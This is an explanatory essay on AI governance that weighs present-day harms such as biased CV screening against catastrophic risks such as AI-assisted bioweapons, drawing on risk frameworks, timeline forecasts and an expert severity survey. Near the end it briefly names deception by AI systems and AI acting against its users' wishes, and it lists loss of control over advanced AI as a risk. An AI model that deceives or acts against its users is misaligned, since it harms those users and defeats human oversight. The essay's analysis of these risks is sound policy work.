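# Governing AI risks that differ in time horizon and severity

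## Why one policy has to deal with very different risks

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards and company rules that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It deals with harms that differ in severity, meaning how bad they would be, and in time horizon, meaning how far ahead people expect them. Present-day harms include discrimination in hiring and fraud with faked voices or video. Catastrophic risks are possibilities of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with an AI model's help. Mostly the same parliaments, regulators and companies have to respond to both kinds with limited money and staff, and a rule designed for one can work badly for the other.

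### Two cases

The first example is software that screens CVs. When an employer gets hundreds of applications for one post, the software compares each with the job description, and recruiters start with the best matches. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit that began in 2023, applicants allege that tools from the software company Workday put Black, female, disabled and over-40 job seekers at a disadvantage. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest additions to the suit, including a claim that the software can reject people based on "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their work history,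 but she has not ruled on who is right. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the great majority of them, and the judge will hear its request to break up the group on March 9, 2027.

Researchers can test a model for bias without waiting for the court by giving it the same CV twice, changing only the name, and comparing the answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models this way, with 24,024 pairs of candidates per model, asking each time whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with distinctively Black names, or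 about two extra interviews per hundred applications. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. The gap between men and women changed direction in much the same way.

In a second experiment, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by roughly 1 to 3%. Part of the gap came from descriptive words ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women) that the researchers had added deliberately, because real CVs and references often contain such words. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek favoured women in the interview test, while a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men in the salary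 test. Neither team examined the commercial products in the lawsuit. Still, the two results show that it is unsafe to assume which group a tool will disadvantage without testing it on the specific decision.

The other case is an advanced model that could help someone cause mass harm. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, tests each new one for this before release. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic therefore released the model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and blocks dangerous requests in biology. Mythos has looser blocks, and only individuals and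 organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it. The company kept this arrangement for the next version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Several other developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert assessment. It is much less clear how much such help raises the actual danger. Making such weapons involves practical obstacles that a chatbot does not remove, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the experts still see substantial uncertainty. Safeguards can also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable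 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 for this reason, though work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

### Risk and the steps of managing it

Two general guides supply most of the vocabulary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), warns organisations that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources, and advises them to put their effort where the assessed risk and potential impact are highest. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, applies to any kind of risk in any organisation. It includes a clause on allocating resources and a step at which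 an organisation weighs its risks against criteria and decides where to act.

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

If one hazard is certain to kill 10 people and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000, both come to 10 expected deaths, but many people would treat them differently. Multiplying likelihood by harm also can't be used to compare lost jobs with lost lives until somebody chooses a common unit. This is one reason organisations often prefer a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, drew one for society as a whole. They put discrimination by AI systems at extremely high likelihood and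 comparatively lower impact, and human extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They offered these placements only as illustrations, but readers who dispute them can at least see where they disagree.

ISO 31000 breaks the work into steps: identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them, then monitor and review. Applying these steps to the two cases shows where the cases differ.

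Bias in a CV-screening tool and malicious use of an AI model are both fairly easy to identify as risks. Malicious use is harder to analyse, which means estimating its likelihood and severity. An auditor can test for bias by sending thousands of paired CVs through the tool and counting the results. Nobody can run thousands of attempted attacks, so a developer tests what the model knows and can do, then judges what a malicious person might achieve with it. According to NIST, failing to measure a risk properly does not make it high or low, so a weak measurement is no reason for either reassurance or alarm.

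Evaluation means comparing the result with a limit on what is acceptable. NIST offers a way to rank risks but does not prescribe a tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. It does say that if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring, or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk. Present-day harm and catastrophic risk can therefore both justify the strongest response, on different grounds. The rule does not specify whether a two-point gap in interviews counts as "severe", or how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is "present".

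Sætra and Danaher list the four standard options for treatment: tolerate the risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity. An employer could accept a very small gap, adjust the tool, make the vendor pay for damages, or go back to reading the CVs. Transfer looks attractive to a company but does much less for society, because the rejected applicant still doesn't have the job. The risk left after treatment is called the residual risk.

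Review is the step most easily skipped, and both cases suggest that skipping it is a mistake. The direction of bias in OpenAI's models changed between 2023 and 2024, so an employer who relied on an old audit could be correcting for a bias that no longer existed. Anthropic's first set of biology blocks was far too broad.

### Laws, standards and company frameworks

Three kinds of instrument contain instructions for organisations to do these things. The instruments differ in who writes them and what happens to organisations that ignore them.

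A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can enforce it. The Workday plaintiffs rely on federal law against age and disability discrimination and on California statutes. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers with different duties, and recruitment tools fall into one of the stricter ones.

A standard is a text that experts agree on within a body such as ISO. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. ISO describes ISO 31000 as good-practice guidelines and does not offer it as a basis for certification. BSI, the British standards body, notes in the foreword to its edition, *Risk management* (2018), that compliance does not protect anybody in court.

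A company framework is a set of commitments that an AI developer writes for itself, describing the tests it will run and the safeguards it intends to add as its models grow more capable. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic's finding about weapons came out of such a framework. One weakness is that the company sets the threshold, judges whether its own model has crossed it, and can change it later unless a law prevents that. An advantage is that the developer can test a model before release, when outsiders may not even know it exists.

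A federal judge will decide whether thousands of applicants may sue Workday together, whereas Anthropic itself decided who may use Mythos.

### Two research communities

The people who study these problems have also tended to work apart. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate research communities. One focused on immediate or imminent problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other on less certain, longer-term concerns such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected. They argued that today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what happens much later, so those who worry about the distant future have a stake in present decisions. Those who work on present problems could in turn use the other group's forecasting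 and contingency planning.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sketches the separate origins of the two communities. AI safety began with philosophers who feared that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, and then became a technical programme for keeping systems under control. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and studies fairness and accountability in systems already in use. If a hiring tool is biased, a safety researcher will tend to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past hiring decisions it learned from and who is accountable for the result.

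It is hard to tell from the headline figures how deep the split goes. They are good evidence that researchers specialise, but weak evidence that the two fields are hostile to each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Yet among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers by how they treat the other side and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That category includes any paper that never mentions the other field, and a paper on fairness statistics has no particular reason to discuss bioweapons. Only 32 papers were openly hostile.

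In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, issued a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied, among other things, that such warnings distract from harms already under way. Sætra and Danaher thought the two sides were often arguing about different things. Assessing a risk means asking how likely it is and how bad it would be, while the politics of risk concerns who chooses the risks that get assessed, whose evidence counts, and who gains or loses when a given risk becomes the topic of debate. Two people could agree on the odds of an AI-assisted attack and still disagree about whether a parliament should spend the year on it. Better tests can narrow a dispute over the odds, but they will do little to satisfy someone who objects to the agenda itself, or who thinks that calling any risk assessment "objective" is already a political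 move.

Sætra and Danaher nevertheless hoped that two principles of ordinary risk management could help. Proportionality requires that the burden of a measure fit the risk it addresses. Alignment, in the risk-management sense, requires that responses to different risks fit together. Sætra and Danaher compared the situation to a chemical company, where competent managers would both prevent spills this year and prepare for changes that threaten the whole business. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the company has one board, one budget and one set of owners who lose money either way. With AI, the rejected applicant, the possible victim of an attack and the firm that would pay for safeguards are different parties, and no single board weighs their interests. Sætra and Danaher also doubted that the harshest critics would ever meet to agree on a risk matrix.

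### Three questions for a single policy

Anyone writing rules for both cases faces three decisions, one of which is how strong the response should be. Blocking nearly all biology questions would make a model harder to misuse but would also stop a good deal of medical research. Banning software that screens job applicants would end the software's biases but leave employers with human recruiters, who are also biased.

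Policymakers also have to decide how soon to act. The Workday suit began in 2023, and the hearing on whether applicants may sue as a group is in March 2027. A court can still award damages to someone who lost a job in the meantime, but it can do little to repair the harm from a mass-casualty attack. That is a reason to act early to prevent such attacks, even though the evidence about them is weakest and the chance of regulating too much is therefore greatest.

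The last question is who loses out when a policy addresses a risk. If an agency assigns all ten of its technical staff to auditing hiring tools, it has none left to test frontier models. The measures also burden particular people, such as the biologist whose harmless question a filter refuses and the small employer who has to pay for an audit.

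## What "near-term" and "long-term" risk mean

People who work on AI governance usually call discrimination in hiring a near-term risk, and a mass-casualty attack or a loss of human control over AI a long-term one. These labels already fit badly. Anthropic's finding about weapons concerned a model it then released, so at least part of that "long-term" risk exists now.

Writers also disagree about how long the terms are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, borrows a scheme from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which the near term is about the next year, the medium term is one to three years away, and the longer term is anything beyond that. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) uses "medium-term" for five to ten years ahead. A harm four years away is therefore long-term on the first scale but too soon to count as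 medium-term on the second.

### Four dimensions under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone looked at how researchers had defined the labels and found four separate dimensions in the definitions. One author had defined near-term issues by date, as problems society already faces, but long-term issues by technology, as problems that would mostly arise only with much more advanced AI, so the two labels weren't opposites.

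"Capabilities" refers to whether a problem comes from today's AI systems or far more advanced ones. "Impacts" refers to when society feels the effects. A biased CV-screening tool is near-term in its capabilities but may be long-term in its impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and they worry that researchers who merge the two dimensions may neglect such questions.

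"Certainty" separates well-understood problems from speculative ones. A smaller pension is long-term on impacts but near-term on certainty. If employers turn someone away throughout her forties, she will feel the loss in her late sixties, but anyone who knows the pension rules can calculate it now. The reverse is true of biological weapons, since the model is available today but the likelihood of an attack is very uncertain.

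"Extremity" concerns whether to study impacts of every size or give priority to the largest. Speculative problems can be small. For example, an assistant that gradually made one user less open to other people's views would do a small harm that is very hard to establish.

Only capabilities and impacts have much to do with time. Certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a problem, and they conflict because the largest possible harms tend to be the least certain. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the split between the two research communities. It also leads people to argue about dates when they disagree about something else. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell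 replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that stage than about timing.

Paired labels are still in use. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), on AI policy in Africa, acknowledges Prunkl and Whittlestone's caution but still divides the field into "proximate" and "structural" safety, partly because each places different demands on institutions. That is a fair reason to keep two categories, but labels based on timing don't convey this difference in demands.

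### When harm occurs, shows, lasts and needs action

A regulator needs to know when a harm will occur, when it will become visible, how long it will last, and when action must begin to prevent or limit it. "Time horizon" covers only the first of these.

People may not notice a harm until long after it begins. It took thousands of paired CVs to find the two-point gap in interviews that Gao and colleagues measured, so no single applicant could have noticed it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why harms that build up through repeated use tend to show late. No single event draws attention to them. Their causes are also hard to separate. If a person grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. And researchers have to follow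 people for months to study these harms, whereas anyone can inspect a dangerous answer in a log. The paper's argument rests on a comparison with social media and doesn't show that assistants cause such harms.

The latest time to begin acting depends on how long the response takes:

latest start = date by which protection must work − time needed to put it in place

A distant harm can require earlier action than a nearer one if it takes longer to prevent. Suppose a harm could occur in 2032 and the only good protection is an international inspection scheme that takes six years to negotiate and staff. Work has to start in 2026. If a developer can prevent a harm due in 2027 with a week's software update, that work can start months later. For the same reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts a short intervention window, along with frequency and speed of spread, among the things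 that make a risk urgent.

| Risk | Harm occurs | Harm becomes visible | Harm lasts | Action must begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a CV-screening tool | Whenever a biased tool is in use | When someone audits the tool | Months, or a whole career | Now |
| Attack with a weapon made with a model's help | Any time after release | During or soon after the attack | Permanently for the dead | Before release |
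| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Gradually, perhaps already | Years later | Until people relearn them | While skilled people can still teach |
| Loss of control over much more advanced AI | Unknown | Possibly too late | Possibly permanently | Years ahead |

### The Collingridge dilemma

By the time a harm is visible, the easiest moment to act has often passed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but that once the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Effects show only when many people use the technology, and by then companies and users have adapted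 to it. For example, an employer that has replaced its recruiters with AI can't easily go back to having people read CVs.

Societies have controlled some technologies in time, so the dilemma is not literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Late control worked because the chemistry of the pollution was familiar, even though the cars were new. Aviation and nuclear power succeeded by building redundant safety into standard designs and a limited number of facilities. The article finds control harder where people's behaviour and politics shape the risk, or where a technology is diffuse and loosely defined. By this standard, hiring bias looks relatively manageable, since courts and testers already know what discrimination is, while general-purpose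 AI looks harder to control.

According to the article, catching up late worked for cars, but it is good enough only if the damage doesn't cause sudden collapse or become irreversible. Unfair rejections come much closer to meeting that condition than a pandemic would.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later, by keeping alternatives available, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and managing entrenchment. An employer following this advice would keep paying some staff who can assess applicants by hand. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that governments act on the best available evidence, state the uncertainties and revise their measures, rather than wait for definitive proof or impose broad restrictions based on speculation. This is good advice for any measure that can be revised, but it is less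 useful when the first failure might leave no chance to revise.

### Harms that outlast or outgrow their label

Discrimination in hiring is "near-term" because it happens now, but a quick decision can do damage for decades. Suppose an employer followed salary estimates like those in the experiment by Keita and colleagues and paid a woman 2% less than a man with the same CV. If both then received the same percentage rises, she would earn 2% less than him every year for the rest of her career. Over forty years, she would lose 80% of an average year's pay, or nearly ten months' pay. The experiment measured estimates, not wages, and a later employer might close the gap.

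A gradual loss of skills is even harder to classify as near-term or long-term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. It also found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A publisher that hires no junior writers this year may see only the savings until it needs experienced editors in ten years, and training them would then take another ten.

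Institutions could decay in a similar way. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation, which workers can withhold by striking and officials by refusing to comply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people lose this influence if AI replaces their participation. If so, the process might begin with ordinary software purchases, and the loss could become permanent without any sudden jump in AI abilities. Kulveit and colleagues regard such a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe, one that either ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential.

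### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an abrupt and a gradual path to existential catastrophe. Under what it calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, leads to extinction or unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller, less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

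In a decisive catastrophe, one AI system with access to nearly everything causes the disruption, so the damage spreads quickly and in one direction. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each disturb part of society, and the disturbances reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but this one has unstable markets, no shared source of reliable information and governments that can't cooperate.

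If accumulative catastrophes are possible, some present-day harms could also be early stages of a catastrophe, so it makes little sense to assign present-day harms and catastrophic risks to separate communities. Kasirzadeh concludes that governance needs both central control of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor how harms combine across sectors.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and the world recovered from the pandemic.

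The most serious objection is that people would resist as the danger grew. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that the people in them watch their society decline and hardly resist. In the past, people have organised, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI. Such resistance can slow a harmful trend, reverse it or cause a different crisis.

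The criticism is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as disruptions accumulate. But she mostly assumes this shrinkage, and her whole argument depends on it. Jedlička's evidence is also mixed. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. His objection is a good reason to doubt that accumulating disruptions end in irreversible collapse, but a much weaker reason to ignore them, since resistance depends on people noticing the harm in time.

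### Forecasts that disagree by decades

A catastrophe within five years would be near-term by date but long-term by capabilities, certainty and extremity. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) places the misalignment of superintelligent AI "5-10+ years" away, notes that nobody has observed a case, and urges governments to turn to demonstrable harms. Its objection is mainly about evidence, so an earlier date would not answer it. Objections based on the date, however, depend heavily on whose forecast people read.

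In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

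The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. It asked them about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

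These forecasts concern different things. A superhuman researcher could work inside one company for years before anyone sells an affordable system that beats good accountants and lawyers. But the different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Outperforming top experts is a higher standard than outperforming the 90th percentile, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of it happening before 2028 at 35–65%. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance (0.80 × 0.25) of meeting the lower standard by 2039, assuming the medians can be roughly combined by multiplying them.

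The panel also answered about six months earlier, and there were signs that it was underestimating the pace of progress. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. The evaluator METR measured three hours and six minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. However, the largest influence on the November forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which is a wide range to support such a large revision.

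The AI Futures Project's dates moved a great deal within the year. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027. A law that sorted risks by expected date would have needed an amendment between August and November, but passing a law or training an inspector still takes as long as it did in the summer.

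### Which time should govern policy

The best guide to the timing of policy is when action must begin. That date depends partly on when the harm would occur, and how long the harm would last indicates how much damage a late start would do. How visible a risk is makes the worst guide of the four, because regulators who wait for clear signs tend to respond to whatever is easiest to see.

When to start preparing depends partly on the forecast. A country that needs three years to build an office that can inspect advanced models should have begun in 2024 if it wants the office ready for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it can wait until 2047 if it is preparing for the panel's milestone in 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out a common response to this problem. Testing facilities, trained staff and monitoring would be useful on either timeline,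 so starting early wastes little even if the forecast is wrong. The argument works for that kind of capacity, but not for measures that would be serious mistakes if advanced AI came late, such as a long ban on useful products.

Waiting also has some value, since people who act later will know more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that if the danger is centuries away, acting now is unlikely to affect it and future people will be better placed to respond. That is reasonable if the danger is so distant, but even the slower of the two forecasts gives a substantial chance of very capable AI by 2039, and courts can take years to respond, as in the Workday case.

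A rule based on start dates is also easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that time is running out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely", but this is true of almost any policy issue. Advocates should have to name the event after which their measure would be too late and say how long the measure takes to work. Some can do this precisely. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies, so tests for dangerous abilities have to come first.

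A harm that is already occurring has a start date of now, and every month of delay adds more rejected applicants. That is a reason to act on it promptly, though critics who put present-day harms first may worry that harms without a dramatic deadline will always have to wait. Choosing is harder when several risks have the same start date and a government has staff for only one of them. Start dates can't determine which risk should go first, or whether harm to people decades from now should count for less.

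## How severity is measured across unlike harms

A government with staff for only one of several equally urgent risks has to compare how severe they are. Comparing two power cuts is fairly easy, but it is much harder to compare a hiring tool that rejects qualified women with a cyberattack on a hospital, or either with damage to an election, even if everyone agrees on how likely each one is.

### What makes one harm worse than another

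Severity depends on how many people a harm affects, how badly it affects each of them, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and who bears it. A total in dollars or deaths leaves out most of this. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to take $100 from each of 10,000 people steals the same $1 million as one who takes a single couple's life savings, but only the couple may have to sell their house.

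A harm that builds up over years can be easier to reverse than one that happens in seconds. An employer who has underpaid a woman for twenty years can give her most of the money back, but if a clinic leaks a patient's psychiatric records, nobody can make the people who read them forget.

How a harm is distributed matters even when the total is the same. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants. If the errors are random, each applicant has a 2% risk of being wrongly rejected. If all 200 belong to a minority of 1,000 applicants, each member of that minority has a 20% risk, and may face the same tool again at the next employer.

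Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each of these things counts. Counting the victims more carefully won't settle that.

### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks on one severity scale. The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Descriptions called anchors define what each level means in each area. The table gives the anchors for four areas.

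| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
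| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

Some rows contain odd equivalents. "Systemic discrimination" counts as a minor harm, on the same level as a loss of $10,000. The anchors also unintentionally imply several prices for a life. At the top of level 3, 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each.

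Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that experts needed a common rubric to compare such different harms, and that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 risks. They adapted the best rubric they could find, tested it with six experts who talked through their reasoning, and revised it in response. For example, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss has no level. They think a better rubric would need its own study, in which experts first agreed on the anchors.

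The scale loses other information even if its anchors are right. According to MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. An attack that kills 50 people therefore scores 3 whether or not it also costs $50 million and shuts down a region's hospitals. Level 5 begins at a million deaths and includes human extinction, which would kill more than 8,000 times as many, so experts who think extinction is different in kind from other disasters have no way to record that.

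The choice of areas also determines whose suffering is counted. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, in case they turn out to be sentient, but none of the ten areas covered such harm. Experts struggled to rate this risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

A more basic objection is that rights don't belong on such a scale. A payment can't make up for a government stopping a citizen from voting, and many people would say the same about being denied equal treatment at work. This is a good reason not to treat the levels as exchange rates between harms, but a weaker reason to avoid comparison altogether, because a government implicitly compares harms whenever it decides which office to staff.

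### What the experts estimated

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

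These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

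A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system acting against its users' wishes. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

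The intervals show how much the panel's average might shift with a different group of similar experts, not how far the whole panel could be wrong. They overlap so much that the order within the top five means little.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

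Experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7% when they assumed mitigation. Saeri and colleagues caution that this drop may not mean races are unusually easy to fix, because risks that start higher have more room to fall, and the study can't separate that effect from a real belief that mitigation would work. The researchers also kept the description of mitigation short on purpose, so experts may have had different policies in mind. They didn't ask experts what each measure would cost or how well it would work, so the ranking alone can't determine a budget.

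Unfair discrimination was not in the top five. It was also not among the five risks whose chance of causing a catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigation, so its chance in that scenario was between 5% and 10%. Experts could think a catastrophe unlikely and still expect discrimination to cause harm. One put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and 0% on catastrophe, reasoning that biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare are spreading without adequate safeguards. Another argued that governments already use AI to discriminate deliberately and that people die as a result, citing China's treatment of Uyghurs as an example.

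The rubric also keeps severity ratings for discrimination low. For differential treatment, only global oppression reaches level 5, and a biased CV-screening tool could hardly cause that. People who prioritize present-day harms could fairly reply that the rubric's anchors determined much of the ranking before any expert answered.

### Why averages and risk matrices mislead

The ranking by mean severity has a separate problem. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies the number of each level by the probability that experts gave it and adds up the results:

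mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Suppose risk A always causes harm at level 3, while risk B is equally likely to cause harm at level 1 or level 5. Both have a mean severity of 3. On the rubric's financial anchors, however, A costs between $1 million and $100 million, while B costs almost nothing half the time and at least $100 billion the other half. B's expected loss is therefore at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times A's.

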